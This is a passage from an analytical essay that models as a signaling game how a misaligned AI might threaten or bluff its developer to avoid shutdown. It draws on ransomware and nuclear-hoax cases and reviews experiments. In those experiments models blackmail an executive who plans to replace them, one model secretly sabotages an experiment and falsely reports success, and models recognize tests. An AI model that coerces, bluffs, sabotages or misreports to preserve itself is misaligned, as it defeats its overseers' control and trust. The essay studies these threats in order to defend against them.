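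This result describes where behavior settles. A penalty would reduce bluffing until companies noticed that threats had become more credible, and with AI there may be so few threats that this would take years. The result also depends on the penalty falling only on bluffs that fail. If the company could later discover that it had conceded to an empty threat, and could then impose a loss greater than *g*, bluffing would never be worthwhile. Only AIs with footholds would threaten, the company would concede to all 50, and its average cost would halve to $150 million. But the company would have to establish that a foothold never existed, which it could not do when the threat arrived.

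Reducing *p* works much better. If better security cuts it from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, β falls to about 3 per cent and threats of any kind arrive in only 4 per cent of cases. Bluffs work only if enough threats are real, so bluffing becomes rarer when real threats do.

For the AI that faces deletion on Friday, *b* is near zero, so γ is also near zero. As long as *p* is below μ*, the most desperate system should therefore have the least success with an unproven threat.

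### A promise to refuse

Suppose the company could bind itself to refuse every threat, and every AI believed it. An AI without a foothold wouldn't threaten, since it could only lose. An AI with a foothold wouldn't either, unless it wanted to carry out the attack for its own sake. The commitment would prevent at least the 150 bluffs, and possibly all 200 threats.

When *p* is below μ*, this promise doesn't raise the company's average cost. Even if all 50 AIs with footholds threaten anyway, refusing them costs an average of $300 million, the same as in the mixed equilibrium. When *p* is above μ*, the promise could raise or lower the cost. At a *p* of 30 per cent, conceding to everyone costs $1.6 billion on average. Refusing everyone costs nothing if it deters the AIs with footholds, and $1.8 billion if it doesn't.

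The promise to refuse is hard to keep once a threat arrives. If the promise has deterred the bluffers, whoever still threatens probably has a foothold, so the company's μ jumps from 5 per cent to nearly 100. The more bluffers the promise deters, the higher μ rises when a threat does come, and the higher the expected cost of refusing. Conceding now has an expected cost of $3 billion and refusing has an expected cost of $6 billion, so the board will want to make an exception. AIs that foresee the exception will threaten whether or not they have a foothold, and the promise will no longer deter bluffers.

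A defender that expects many threats has some reason to hold firm, because other AIs learn from each concession that its promise to refuse is worthless. A company that expects only one threat has much less reason to. It might do better if it couldn't make the decision itself, for instance because a law forbids payment. But this only moves the problem to the government, which must be willing to enforce the law while a hospital or bank is under threat.

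### Rebuilding as a third choice

Suppose the company can also rebuild its network for $400 million, which removes nine-tenths of the expected loss from refusing. At a μ of 25 per cent, refusing and conceding each cost $1.5 billion, while rebuilding costs $550 million in total. Rebuilding is cheaper than conceding at every value of μ, so the company never gives in to the $1 billion demand, and an AI that wants only the concession has no reason to bluff.

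An AI that wants disruption now has more reason to bluff than before. The company prefers rebuilding to a plain refusal once μ exceeds about 7.4 per cent, and for an AI that profits from the rebuild, this threshold replaces the old one of 25 per cent. If AIs with footholds still threaten, about two-thirds of those without footholds now bluff, and threats reach 675 of the 1,000 companies. If the rebuild cost only $50 million, the threshold would fall below 1 per cent, every AI would threaten and every company would rebuild. A cheap precaution therefore protects against extortion but encourages threats meant to disrupt, so a defender would want to know whether an AI aims to extort or to disrupt.

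If the AI claims to have a copy of the weights, rebuilding might remove only a tenth of the expected loss. Rebuilding would then cost $1.75 billion in total at a μ of 25 per cent, more than either alternative. The company would never choose it, and the original mixed equilibrium would remain.

### An AI that would rather keep quiet

Suppose that a refusal leads to a thorough search, and that an AI with a foothold values it at one and a half times the concession. Then *h* is 1.5*g*, and the AI will threaten only if it expects the company to concede at least 60 per cent of the time. In the mixed equilibrium the company concedes 20 per cent of the time, so the AI keeps quiet. Every threat now comes from a bluffer, the company refuses them all, and the bluffers give up too. With *p* below μ*, the only equilibrium outcome is that nobody threatens. (With *p* above μ*, a company that always concedes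 can still attract threats from everyone, since even an AI with a lot to lose will ask if it is sure to be paid. If the company searches after conceding as well, that may fail too.)

This suggests that a firm rule of searching after every threat is a better policy than punishing bluffers. The rule raises *h* a lot but *b* very little, and threats lose their credibility once *h* exceeds *b*. Punishing bluffers raises *b*, which only makes threats more credible.

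The policy's drawback is that silence is no longer reassuring. In the mixed equilibrium, all 50 AIs with footholds make threats, so the 800 companies that hear nothing can be certain they are safe, although that certainty was never very believable. If AIs with footholds keep quiet, a company that hears nothing should still put the probability of a foothold at 5 per cent, and an AI that has decided not to threaten may still decide to attack.

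Keeping quiet can also be a compromise between two audiences. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* describes a nation with one rival inclined to attack if the nation is weak and another inclined to strike first if the nation is growing strong. In some conditions, the nation does best to tell neither rival anything. An AI might be in a similar position if its developer would readily retire a harmless system and its government would seize a dangerous one.

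### Ransomware gangs that claim to have stolen data

The closest published model concerns *double extortion*, in which a gang encrypts a victim's files and also threatens to publish stolen copies. The victim can see the encryption but often can't tell whether the gang took anything. *Deception in Double Extortion Ransomware Attacks* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2023) models this as a signaling game. The gang learns whether it managed to steal data, then sets a ransom and decides whether to send evidence, such as a list of files or a few samples. Evidence costs something to prepare, and more if the gang has to fake it. The victim then pays or refuses, and can't negotiate.

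They find five equilibria in which nobody randomizes. In two of them only a gang that has the data sends evidence. The victim then pays either everyone, with a higher ransom for proven theft, or only the gangs with evidence. In another, all gangs send evidence and the victim pays. In the remaining two nobody sends any, and the victim pays in one and refuses in the other. (Their condition for this last case is inconsistent: the description says that the victim would not pay on the average chance of theft, and the formal proposition says the reverse.)

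To see which equilibrium is likely, Meurs and colleagues chose values based on Dutch police and incident-response cases. They set the chance of data theft at 60 per cent, the cost of recovering without the gang's key at 20 units, the harm from publication at 10, and the legal and other costs of paying at 10. Because even fake evidence seems fairly cheap to produce, they expect gangs to claim theft whether or not it happened, and victims to pay. With these values, a victim would pay about 20 units if sure of the theft and 10 if sure there was none. When every gang claims theft, the victim pays about 16, so gangs that stole nothing gain 6 units and gangs that did steal data lose 4.

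Making lies more expensive also backfires here. In one example, raising the cost of faking evidence from 2.5 to 7.5 increases the gang's average profit from 3.95 to 4.95. The higher cost stops gangs from lying altogether, and the victim then pays the full price to those with real evidence. The penalty on failed bluffs works through a different mechanism, but it also helps whoever is telling the truth by deterring liars.

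Their cases also show that evidence can weaken a threat. One victim with good backups saw a list of files that included customer data and paid to keep it private. Another decided from its list that the files were unimportant and refused to pay. An AI that proves its foothold would similarly reveal something about *L* as well as μ, and the company might learn that *L* is lower than it had feared.

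As in other ransomware models, the victim has already lost its files. The victim pays most of the ransom to recover them, and the doubtful claim of theft only adds a premium. If the recovery cost in the calibration is zero, as it would be for an AI that had locked nothing, the victim would pay nothing even for a proven theft, because the costs of paying cancel out the harm from publication. The finding that victims pay liars therefore doesn't directly apply to such an AI.

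The model also assumes that both sides know the overall chance of theft, which Meurs and colleagues admit is a strong assumption even for ransomware. There is no comparable record of incidents for AI. A system that works inside the company may also be able to fake evidence with almost no effort, since it could list files it is authorized to read. For some signaling costs, there is no equilibrium without randomizing, because a gang without data wants to imitate one that has it, and the gang with data wants to be distinguishable. The mixed equilibrium derived above applies in such cases.

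In *Double-sided Information Asymmetry in Double Extortion Ransomware*, Meurs, Cartwright and Cartwright model a gang that is itself unsure how much the stolen files matter to the victim. The victim's private knowledge lowers the gang's profit. The game above assumes that the AI knows μ*, so it probably overstates how well an AI would do if it had to guess what a company would lose.

### Whether a theft would have gone unnoticed

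*A Simple Data Exfiltration Game* (Caulfield, 2025) models data theft but does not include threats. An attacker already inside a network chooses a route and a speed for copying data out, and the defender sets the level of unusual traffic that triggers an alert. Strict settings stop nearly all theft but produce many false alarms, each of which costs money to investigate. In the basic example, both sides randomize, and the attacker steals about 1.1 of 20 units of data on average.

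The model doesn't include messages, so it can't be used to determine when bluffing is worthwhile. It is more useful for estimating *p*. A company that made its alerts less sensitive to spare its engineers false alarms should be less reassured by a month with few alerts, and the same choice may also make it harder to rule out an AI's later claim to have copied something.

Two of Caulfield's assumptions need to change for a theft of model weights. He assumes that the attacker profits from every fragment that gets out, but a small part of a model's weights would be of little use to anyone who wanted to run the model. He also assumes that an alert during a theft always stops it, though he notes that a real investigation might find nothing and let the attacker continue.

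### Doubt as a substitute for weapons

The states in Baliga and Sjöström's model use doubt about their weapons for protection. A small power may try to build advanced weapons and may fail. A big power cannot see the result unless the small power admits inspectors, who never make mistakes. The big power then decides whether to attack. *Doves* never want to, *hawks* always do, and *opportunists* attack only if they think the small power is unarmed. There is also a small chance that the small power is "crazy", meaning it is likely to do something like share its weapons with terrorists.

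In the *full disclosure* equilibrium, the small power always reveals any weapons it has, so opportunists can tell when it has none and attack. It therefore always tries to arm. In the *full ambiguity* equilibrium, it never admits inspectors. Opportunists cannot tell whether it is armed, so some of them hold back. Baliga and Sjöström call this "deterrence by doubt" and cite Saddam Hussein, who told his inner circle that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction but refused to remove the doubt abroad for fear of emboldening his enemies. Since doubt gives some of the protection that weapons would, the small power may not build them.

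A small power that does have weapons also keeps quiet, because if it revealed them, the big power would suspect it of being the crazy type and attack. In a third equilibrium, opportunists demand inspections while doves and hawks send a conciliatory message. This equilibrium fails if hawks are too common, because the message is then no longer reassuring.

The model can be applied to AI by treating a developer as the big power, an AI as the small one and a shutdown as the attack. A developer that shuts down every system it can show to be harmless, but hesitates over the rest, then gives its systems a reason to become dangerous. Baliga and Sjöström trace this problem to the stronger side's inability to promise that it will leave an opponent alone once inspectors have confirmed that the opponent is unarmed. The stronger side can in effect make that promise by not inspecting.

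The comparison is loose. The small power asks only to be left alone, so the game covers "do not shut me down" but not a demand for a thousand processors. The game also assumes perfect inspectors, whereas the previous examples all depend on searches that miss things. A developer can also examine its own system without asking permission, and it usually retires an AI for ordinary commercial reasons rather than because the AI turned out to be defenseless.

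In the model, ambiguity also has no benefit for the big power if weapons are expensive enough or an attempt to build them is unlikely enough to succeed. A small power that isn't crazy then won't try, even when it can't hide the result, so the big power should inspect. A state has little control over what a weapons program costs its rival, but a developer can do a lot to make it harder for an AI to copy its weights or gain a foothold. The harder the developer makes this, the weaker the case for ambiguity.

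## What extortion by people and states shows

Cases of human extortion are the only substantial record of how people respond to threats they cannot check. They give some idea of whether extortionists gain by bluffing and how much a concession lowers the chance of harm, both of which had to be assumed in the models.

### An empty threat that earned money

In March 2016, a group calling itself the Armada Collective began emailing online businesses, threatening denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it stops working. The group asked for 10 to 50 bitcoin, then worth about $4,600 to $23,000. In *Empty DDoS Threats*, Matthew Prince (2016) reported that more than 100 customers and prospective customers of Cloudflare, the website-protection company he runs, had received the threat. Nearly all the recipients he knew of had refused to pay, and neither Cloudflare nor its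 competitors could find a recipient that the group had gone on to attack.

An analyst at Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, found that other recipients had sent the group more than $100,000. Prince also writes of "hundreds of thousands of dollars" and doesn't explain the difference. At the lowest price demanded, $100,000 is about 22 payments, and the campaign needed little more than an email account.

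The senders used the name of an earlier gang, the Armada Collective, which really had attacked its victims before it went silent in November 2015. In January 2016, police arrested alleged members of the gang suspected of being behind it. The new emails invited recipients to search for the name online, and Prince hoped that his article would appear in those searches and make the threats less effective. Four days after he published it, Cloudflare reported the same empty threats under the name of a different gang, Lizard Squad.

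The senders had asked several victims for the same sum at the same Bitcoin address, so they couldn't tell who had paid and, whatever they intended, couldn't treat payers better than refusers. The assurance gap was zero, and anyone who knew about the shared address could have refused without estimating *p*. Prince knew because he had many victims' emails to compare. To a single victim, who could not see this, paying could look sensible on the odds alone. A shop that stood to lose $100,000 from an attack would be right to spend $4,600 if that cut the chance of one by more than 4.6 percentage points.

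He also warned that several other gangs were carrying out their threats at the time. This is roughly what we would expect in the mixed equilibrium, where bluffers are believed because others carry out their threats.

### Claims of stolen data

Ransomware gangs name their victims on "leak sites" and threaten to publish what they took. The research firm Comparitech counted 2,627 claimed attacks in the third quarter of 2026, of which victims had confirmed 247, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (2026). The other claims may also be true, since companies have good reasons to say nothing, but a reader of the leak sites can't tell which ones are.

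Some ransomware gangs' claims concern old attacks. Help Net Security's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026) reports that the gang DeadLock posted most of its victims in one batch in July, apparently from earlier cases it had never listed. Other claims name the wrong victim. In June 2024 the gang LockBit claimed to have 33 terabytes of data from the US Federal Reserve, but the files it released came from a commercial bank, Evolve Bank & Trust.

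Data thieves used to profit greatly from victims' ignorance of what had been stolen. Coveware, a firm that helps victims respond to extortion, estimates that close to 25 per cent of victims paid the gang CL0P after its 2021 thefts from users of software made by Accellion. Coveware's *Why zero day downstream mass data extortion campaigns are losing their bite* (2026) attributes the success of theft-only extortion in that period partly to victims doubting that they could work out what had been taken. Coveware's parent company, Veeam, now tells clients to find out for themselves. In Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026), Coveware's security chief, Ray Umerley, recommends checking samples, testing claims and not overreacting to deadlines, especially with lone attackers, who may overstate what they hold.

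### Sorting nuclear hoaxes

The nuclear extortion letters that American officials have received since 1970 are probably the threats most like a misaligned AI's, both in the size of the claimed loss and in the lack of proof. The physicist Cameron Reed recounts that in 1970 the mayor of Orlando, Florida, found a note on his windshield claiming that someone had hidden a uranium device in the city. A 1974 threat to Boston, which was a hoax, caught the federal government unprepared. Officials rented vans to carry concealed radiation detectors around the city but forgot the tools to install them. According to documents at the National Security Archive, that improvised response led to the creation of the Nuclear Emergency Search Team, or NEST.

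In late 1975 someone demanded $100,000 from the Union Oil Company in Los Angeles and claimed to have hidden a nuclear device on one of its properties. Forty NEST members searched with radiation detectors and concluded after three days that there was no bomb, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Secret Unit*. The FBI caught the extortionist.

The sum was tiny compared with the threatened harm. If an explosion would have cost $100 billion, paying $100,000 would have been worthwhile if it lowered the chance of one by more than one in a million. Searching was a better option for officials, because a three-day search by 40 people was cheap and detectors can pick up radiation from nuclear material.

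But such searches become expensive when letters keep arriving. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, counts more than 350 nuclear extortion threats since 1970 and calls virtually all of them hoaxes. The historian Jeffrey Richelson lists 103, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A History of NEST*, though the two counts may cover different periods or kinds of threat. To avoid wasting time and money by sending out the whole team each time, the government paid for a way to decide which letters deserved a search. *Using stylistic analysis to assess threat messages* (1985) describes a project, begun in 1977, in which specialists from Livermore, Los Alamos, the Syracuse Research Corporation and the RAND Corporation assessed whether threats were credible. Livermore dates its formal credibility assessment program to 1978.

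A long run of hoaxes doesn't justify ignoring the next letter. If 0.9 per cent of such threats were real, 350 in a row would still all be false about one time in 20, and 0.9 per cent is a high risk when a city could be lost. By assessing each letter, officials could take the threats seriously without a full search every time.

The method would be harder to apply to an AI. A human hoaxer who knows little physics may give himself away when he describes his bomb, but a capable language model could write a technically convincing account of an intrusion it never made. Assessors would learn more from checking the details against the defender's records than from judging how expert the message sounded. They would also have no file of 350 earlier cases to compare the message with.

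### What payment bought

In February 2024 British, American and other police took over LockBit's systems. Some of the data they found belonged to victims who had paid, according to the National Crime Agency's *NCA leads international investigation targeting world's most harmful ransomware group*. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) reports that many advisers had recommended payment because LockBit seemed to have a strong financial reason to keep its promises. For a while, outcomes seemed to support this advice.

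Keeping data is different from publishing it, so *s* may have been low for victims who paid LockBit until the raid. Veeam's report accepts that payment may reduce the risk of publication in the short or medium term. The police disproved only the belief that payment had removed LockBit's ability to publish.

In February 2024, hackers using the software of a gang called ALPHV attacked Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims for much of the American health system. Its parent company, UnitedHealth, paid $22 million in bitcoin, and ALPHV then shut down. A hacker who said he had carried out the attack complained that the gang had kept his share and said he still had the data. In April another gang, RansomHub, demanded its own payment and posted samples of the data.

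PowerSchool, which sells software to schools, paid a ransom after a thief took student and teacher records in December 2024. It received a video that purported to show the thief deleting the records. In May 2025, extortionists tried to extort school districts in the United States and Canada with data from the same theft.

Paying has also failed to protect more recent victims. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the South African technology company MIP Holdings paid a gang called The Gentlemen to delete its data in 2026, and that within months the gang was listing MIP's clients as victims. The market-intelligence firm Klue reportedly paid a gang called Icarus in June 2026, but a second gang turned out to have samples of the data. A Coveware specialist interviewed in ASCII.jp's *「身代金を払えば復元できる」は過去の幻想* (2026) mentions one victim who paid eight times.

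These cases can't be used to estimate *s*, because kept promises usually go unreported and the known cases therefore overstate how often payment fails. They do suggest that payment fails because it binds, at best, the person who receives it, while stolen data may be held by the gang, the hacker who used its software, and anyone who has since stolen it from either of them. A claimed copy of an AI's weights raises the same problem. The cases also suggest that a defender should judge *s* over years.

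Two cases give some evidence on *r*, the chance of harm after a refusal. The Swiss train maker Stadler Rail refused to pay $12.3 million, and the gang Everest leaked 201 gigabytes of its data. The state of Berlin refused a demand for about $2.3 million, and the gang Rhysida published more than 5 terabytes. So gangs that really hold data carry out their threats, at least against prominent victims who refuse in public. The assurance gap in such cases is probably positive but smaller than the gangs claim.

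### How many victims pay

Most victims in the latest counts refuse, but the counts differ a great deal because each covers a different group of victims.

Veeam reports that 19 per cent of victims in Coveware's cases paid in the second quarter of 2026, as did 15 per cent of those who had suffered only theft, both record lows. The overall figure includes the theft-only cases, so the rate among the remaining victims was above 19 per cent. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) reports slight rises in the third quarter, though nearly 80 per cent of incidents still ended without payment. In Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey by a security vendor, 48 per cent of victims whose data the attackers had encrypted paid. The insurer Coalition (2026) says that 86 per cent of businesses refused to pay in 2025. Chainalysis puts the payment rate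 for 2025 at 28 per cent, according to TechRadar's *Ransomware payments drop to record low, even as attacks surge*.

| Compiler | Victims counted | Period | Share that paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veeam | Coveware's clients, all cases | Second quarter of 2026 | 19% |
| Veeam | Coveware's clients, theft only | Second quarter of 2026 | 15% |
| Sophos | Survey respondents with encrypted data | 2026 report | 48% |
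| Coalition | Its policyholders | 2025 | 14% |
| Chainalysis, via TechRadar | Ransomware victims, estimated | 2025 | 28% |

Veeam says its data comes from casework and is not a representative sample. Coveware's clients have hired specialists who usually advise against paying, and Coalition's clients are insured. A company that quietly pays on the first day may appear in neither sample. The choice of sample affects the payment rate more than most of the trends do. For 2024, Chainalysis gives a rate of 62.8 per cent, while Coveware's quarterly rates ran from 25 to 36 per cent.

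Records seized from ransomware gangs don't depend on which victims seek help. Of the 119 LockBit affiliates who negotiated with victims, 39 appear never to have received a ransom, according to the National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned*. But this figure counts affiliates rather than attempts, so an affiliate who was paid once in 50 attempts counts the same as one who was paid every time.

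Coveware's lower payment rate for theft is consistent with victims caring about assurance. A victim who pays for a decryption key can test it at once, but one who pays for the deletion of stolen data gets only a promise. Umerley tells boards to ask whether payment changes "the probability, timing, or severity of future harm", which is nearly the definition of the assurance gap. But theft-only victims may instead refuse to pay because they have less to lose, since locked systems can stop a business from operating and a leak often can't.

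Theft-only extortion remains profitable even though few victims pay. A gang called Silent Ransom stole confidential records from law firms, and a few large payments helped push the average payment in Coveware's data to $1.9 million in the second quarter of 2026, while the median fell to $150,000. The gang's internal chats were later leaked, and they identified several victims who had paid to keep their cases secret.

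### Iraq, where doubt preceded an invasion

Doubt can also lead the stronger side to attack. Iraq destroyed most of its chemical and biological weapons in 1991, often in secret and without adequate records, so it couldn't later prove what it had done. In December 2002 it declared that it had none. United Nations inspectors found no stockpiles but couldn't account for everything Iraq had once made. The United States and Britain invaded in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country afterwards, found no stockpiles either.

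Baliga and Sjöström's "deterrence by doubt" assumes that Saddam Hussein kept others guessing on purpose. He gave this some support in 2004, after his capture, when he told an FBI interviewer, George Piro, that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about how the United States would react to his keeping inspectors out. But he was a prisoner awaiting trial and had a motive to present his failures as strategy. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied Iraqi records for *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020), sees less calculation in the regime's behavior. In her account, it feared that admitting old deceptions would bring more punishment and little relief, and it struggled to make its own officials cooperate with inspectors even when it wanted them to.

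Iraq was not bluffing in the usual sense, because it publicly denied having the weapons. Proof that it had none might not have prevented the war, since American leaders had other reasons for wanting Saddam gone.

The invasion of Iraq was partly a precaution, and uncertainty about Iraq's weapons made it look more worthwhile. A developer that can't clear an AI of suspicion might reason similarly and switch it off, even without believing that the hidden copy exists. But the invasion also gives defenders a reason to be wary of precautions, because it cost far more than its planners expected and was meant to remove a capability that didn't exist.

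### Laws against paying

On 3 December 2026 the British government announced plans to ban public bodies, such as hospitals and councils, and operators of critical infrastructure, such as power stations, from making ransomware payments. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* places the ban in a forthcoming National Security Bill, so it is not yet law. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Plans Ransomware Payment Ban and Mandatory Reporting For Firms* notes that the announcement gave no timetable and did not explain enforcement. Eastern Eye's *UK plans ransomware payment ban for hospitals, schools and councils* reports that those who break the rules could face fines, and that the rules should also cover extortion based only on stolen data.

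Other private companies could still pay. Medium and large ones would have to report an attack within 72 hours and tell the authorities about any payment, according to CNA's *Britain to ban ransom payments, tighten cyberattack reporting rules*. In the United States, North Carolina and Florida passed laws in 2021 and 2022 that forbid state and local bodies from paying ransoms.

The government argues that criminals will lose interest in victims who can't pay them. In its consultation, 72 per cent of respondents supported the ban and 60 per cent thought it would deter attacks, according to Mondaq's *The UK's Ransomware Strategy*. Those are opinions about a policy nobody had tried at this scale. The security consultant Jen Ellis told the BBC that a ban might push organizations to become more resilient, but doubted it would stop the crime unless it were much broader.

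Critics doubt that attackers would notice a British ban on ransomware payments. At a 2025 workshop held by RUSI, a defense think tank in London, some participants said that most gangs attack whoever is vulnerable and that British victims are probably less than a tenth of the world total. Help Net Security's *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (2026) raises the possibility that gangs will turn to British companies outside the ban. Computer Weekly's *Ransomware bans won’t stop ransomware. Resilience might* adds that a hospital without its patient records would have to choose between breaking the law and harming patients. The security executive James Neilson objects that many public bodies already have policies against paying. Sophos's survey suggests that public bodies often pay despite such policies, since 72 per cent of the state and local government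 organizations in it paid, the highest share of any sector.

The objection about opportunistic attackers applies much less to an AI that threatens its own developer, because the AI knows whom it is dealing with and may well have read the developer's policy. Displacement remains a problem, because the AI could take its demand to a supplier or a single employee instead. A ban on paying ransoms also wouldn't cover the most likely concession, postponing a shutdown, because that isn't a payment.

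### How an AI differs from a gang

Responders know from past cases how established gangs price ransoms, how they negotiate, whether their decryption keys work and what they leak, so they can roughly forecast *r* and *s*. According to Veeam, responders know much less about the one-person and small-group attackers who made up 17 per cent of cases in the second quarter of 2026. They would know similarly little about a misaligned AI making its first threat. The AI would also lack a gang's commercial reason to keep promises unless it expected to make more threats.

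A gang can also operate where its victims can't reach it. The British government says that most of the groups behind these attacks are based in Russia, where Western police can't arrest them. The Armada Collective's imitators could send 100 false threats and lose nothing when the recipients refused. A developer can switch off an AI that runs on its own servers, unless the AI really has the copy it claims to have elsewhere. Such an AI therefore has more to lose from a failed bluff than a gang does, unless it was about to be deleted anyway.

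Finally, a victim can't take back a ransom, but a developer that agrees to keep an AI running can change its mind. It could postpone Friday's shutdown, search for a month and then shut the AI down. This makes *C* small, so giving way is more tempting than sending $22 million to a stranger. It also means the AI has to keep its threat believable for as long as it wants to keep running, whereas the Armada Collective's imitators needed to be believed only until victims paid.

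## Whether AI systems make threats or bluff

AI systems have made threats, but mostly in experiments designed to provoke them. In the best-known experiments, from 2025, Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers the role of Alex, an agent that reads a fictional company's email and can send messages without approval. The emails reveal that an executive, Kyle Johnson, is having an affair and will replace Alex with another model that day. In the main version, Alex also has instructions to serve American interests, while the company and the replacement model have a global outlook.

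The researchers ruled out alternatives to blackmail with emails implying that colleagues had already failed to change Johnson's mind, that the chief executive and the board were out of reach, and that any successor to Johnson would agree with him. In 100 samples per model, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail 96 per cent of the time, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta 80 per cent, DeepSeek-R1 79 per cent, and GPT-4o 15 per cent. Llama 4 Maverick never did with the original prompt, but did so 12 per cent of the time after the researchers added a little to it.

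Some models blackmailed Johnson even when replacement was the only threat they faced. When Alex had no assigned goal and its successor had the same priorities, Opus 4 still blackmailed him 86 per cent of the time, while GPT-4.1's rate fell to about zero. In a control version with no replacement and no conflict over goals, no model blackmailed anyone.

### The same test on newer models

*From 8B to Frontier*, posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, reran the test on 22 models. Several recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI almost never blackmailed Johnson, even when their instructions said that no human would review their actions. Recent models from Google and DeepSeek nearly always did.

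| Developer | Model in the 2025 test | Blackmail rate | Model in the 2026 rerun | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | 96% | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | 80% | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% |

GPT-4.1 took both tests and scored 91 per cent in the second, so a ten-point gap between the tests means little. Instructions also strongly affect some models. A safety instruction cut DeepSeek V4 Flash's rate from 95 to 10 per cent, but V4 Pro's only from 99 to 64 per cent.

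According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. Training a model on examples of good conduct in similar scenarios reduced misbehavior only from 22 to 15 per cent. Adding the model's reasons for behaving well to those examples reduced it to 3 per cent. A much smaller set of examples, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, worked equally well. Since these examples don't resemble the test, the training probably changed more than the model's answer to one familiar scenario.

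The zeros are still weaker evidence than they look, because newer models often recognize the test. Anthropic declined to publish Haiku 4.5's full results from these scenarios because the model so often said it was in an evaluation, according to the release document quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also identified the scenario as a test in the LessWrong study. When Anthropic asked Opus 4 to decide first whether its situation was real, the model blackmailed Johnson in 55.1 per cent of the samples where it concluded that the situation was real and in 6.5 per cent of those where it concluded that the situation was a test.

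### True secrets and invented powers

The experiments show that some models will coerce people in a contrived setting, but they don't show a model claiming a power it lacks, because Alex's secret was real and Johnson knew it.

A few samples come a little closer to bluffing. Claude Sonnet 3.6 once wrote to Johnson's wife as an automated "Security System" and cited a company policy that did not exist. In the LessWrong study, Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, impersonated another employee and hinted at what might be revealed. Both models lied about who was writing, but the affair they referred to was real.

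To test for bluffing, researchers could remove the affair from the emails and see whether a model facing replacement claims to have a copy of itself elsewhere. No published experiment appears to have done this. The test would estimate β, the rate at which an AI without a foothold makes threats. Suppose a developer puts the probability of a real foothold at 5 per cent and assumes the model would always threaten if it had one. If the model also threatens in half the runs where it has no foothold, a threat raises that probability only to about 10 per cent, compared with 84 per cent if it does so in one run in a hundred. A threat is therefore more alarming from a model that seldom bluffs, unless the model is equally reluctant to make real threats. These estimates assume that the model behaves the same way outside the test.

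A model with real access might act without making a threat. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put models in a simulated AI laboratory where the project leader had overruled the model's objection to an experiment. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that if it cancelled the job openly, the team would restart it. It then replaced the data the experiment depended on with zeros and reported success. Gemini secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs and intervened openly in another eight. Ten of the other models never secretly sabotaged it in a combined 200 runs.

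Gemini had no reason to bargain, since it could achieve its goal alone and a threat would have revealed the plan. This fits the signaling game's prediction that an AI will keep quiet if it would lose more from a search than a bluffer would. In the run described, Gemini admitted what it had done when the project leader asked whether the summary had left out any local changes, so a defender may learn something by asking specific questions before the AI makes any threat.

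### Bluffing with hidden cards

Card games offer a cleaner test of bluffing, because a player can bet as if holding a strong hand and the opponent cannot see the cards. In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) generated 50 two-player betting games and had 12 models play more than 40,000 matches.

One of their games uses only a jack, a queen and a king. Both players know who holds the queen, so the other player must have the king or the jack. In equilibrium, a player with the king always bets, and a player with the jack bluffs with probability 9/13. About 41 per cent of bets are bluffs, and the player with the queen does equally well by calling or folding. The formula for β from the signaling game gives the same 9/13 if *p* is 50 per cent and the victim needs to be 59 per cent sure before it concedes.

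The models bluffed much less than the equilibrium rate, and bettors almost always held the king. GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra both worked out the equilibrium in their reasoning, but GPT-5.4 folded the queen, which was the right response to opponents who hardly ever bluffed. Astra lost six chips each time it bluffed against Llama 3.3 70B, which always called. Astra ranked first across all 50 games but did worse than average in this one. Bluffing at the mathematically correct rate doesn't help against a player who never folds, and an AI would likewise gain nothing by bluffing a defender who always refuses.

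These mistakes don't reflect weak play in general. Shadarevian and colleagues solved 27 of the games and found that the five strongest models tested broke even against an opponent playing the equilibrium. More than 99 per cent of Astra's decisions gave up nothing against such an opponent. But no model randomized as the equilibrium requires. GPT-5.4 came closest to the right proportions. When given the same prompt ten times, Astra changed its answer in only 9 per cent of the situations that called for randomizing. An opponent who knew Astra's habits in these situations could have gained only about 0.02 chips per deal.

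*Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026) suggests why models struggle to bluff at the right frequency. Published poker advice explains how to play one hand, but how often to bluff depends on all the hands a player might hold. A model can therefore give a plausible reason for each bluff and still bluff too often or too rarely overall. A developer could make use of such habits because it can rerun its own model to see what it tends to do, but a hospital threatened by someone else's model can't do this.

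Smaller models have more basic problems. Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, tested three models of 12 to 14 billion parameters in five games with hidden information, including simple poker and Liar's Dice. In 38 combinations of model, game and opponent, a good player would vary its moves with what it saw, but in ten of these the model always made the same move. The researchers also asked the models what they believed about the opponent's hidden state. In most cases, the models' moves suited those beliefs only slightly better than chance. Such models may bluff, but they are unlikely to judge well when to do it.

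*Poker Arena* (2026) measures a model's bluffs partly by whether they work and partly by whether another model judges them intentional. In its worked example, Grok bluffed six times and succeeded four times. Six bluffs are too few to show whether Grok bluffed at a sensible rate.

### Attacks announced and not carried out

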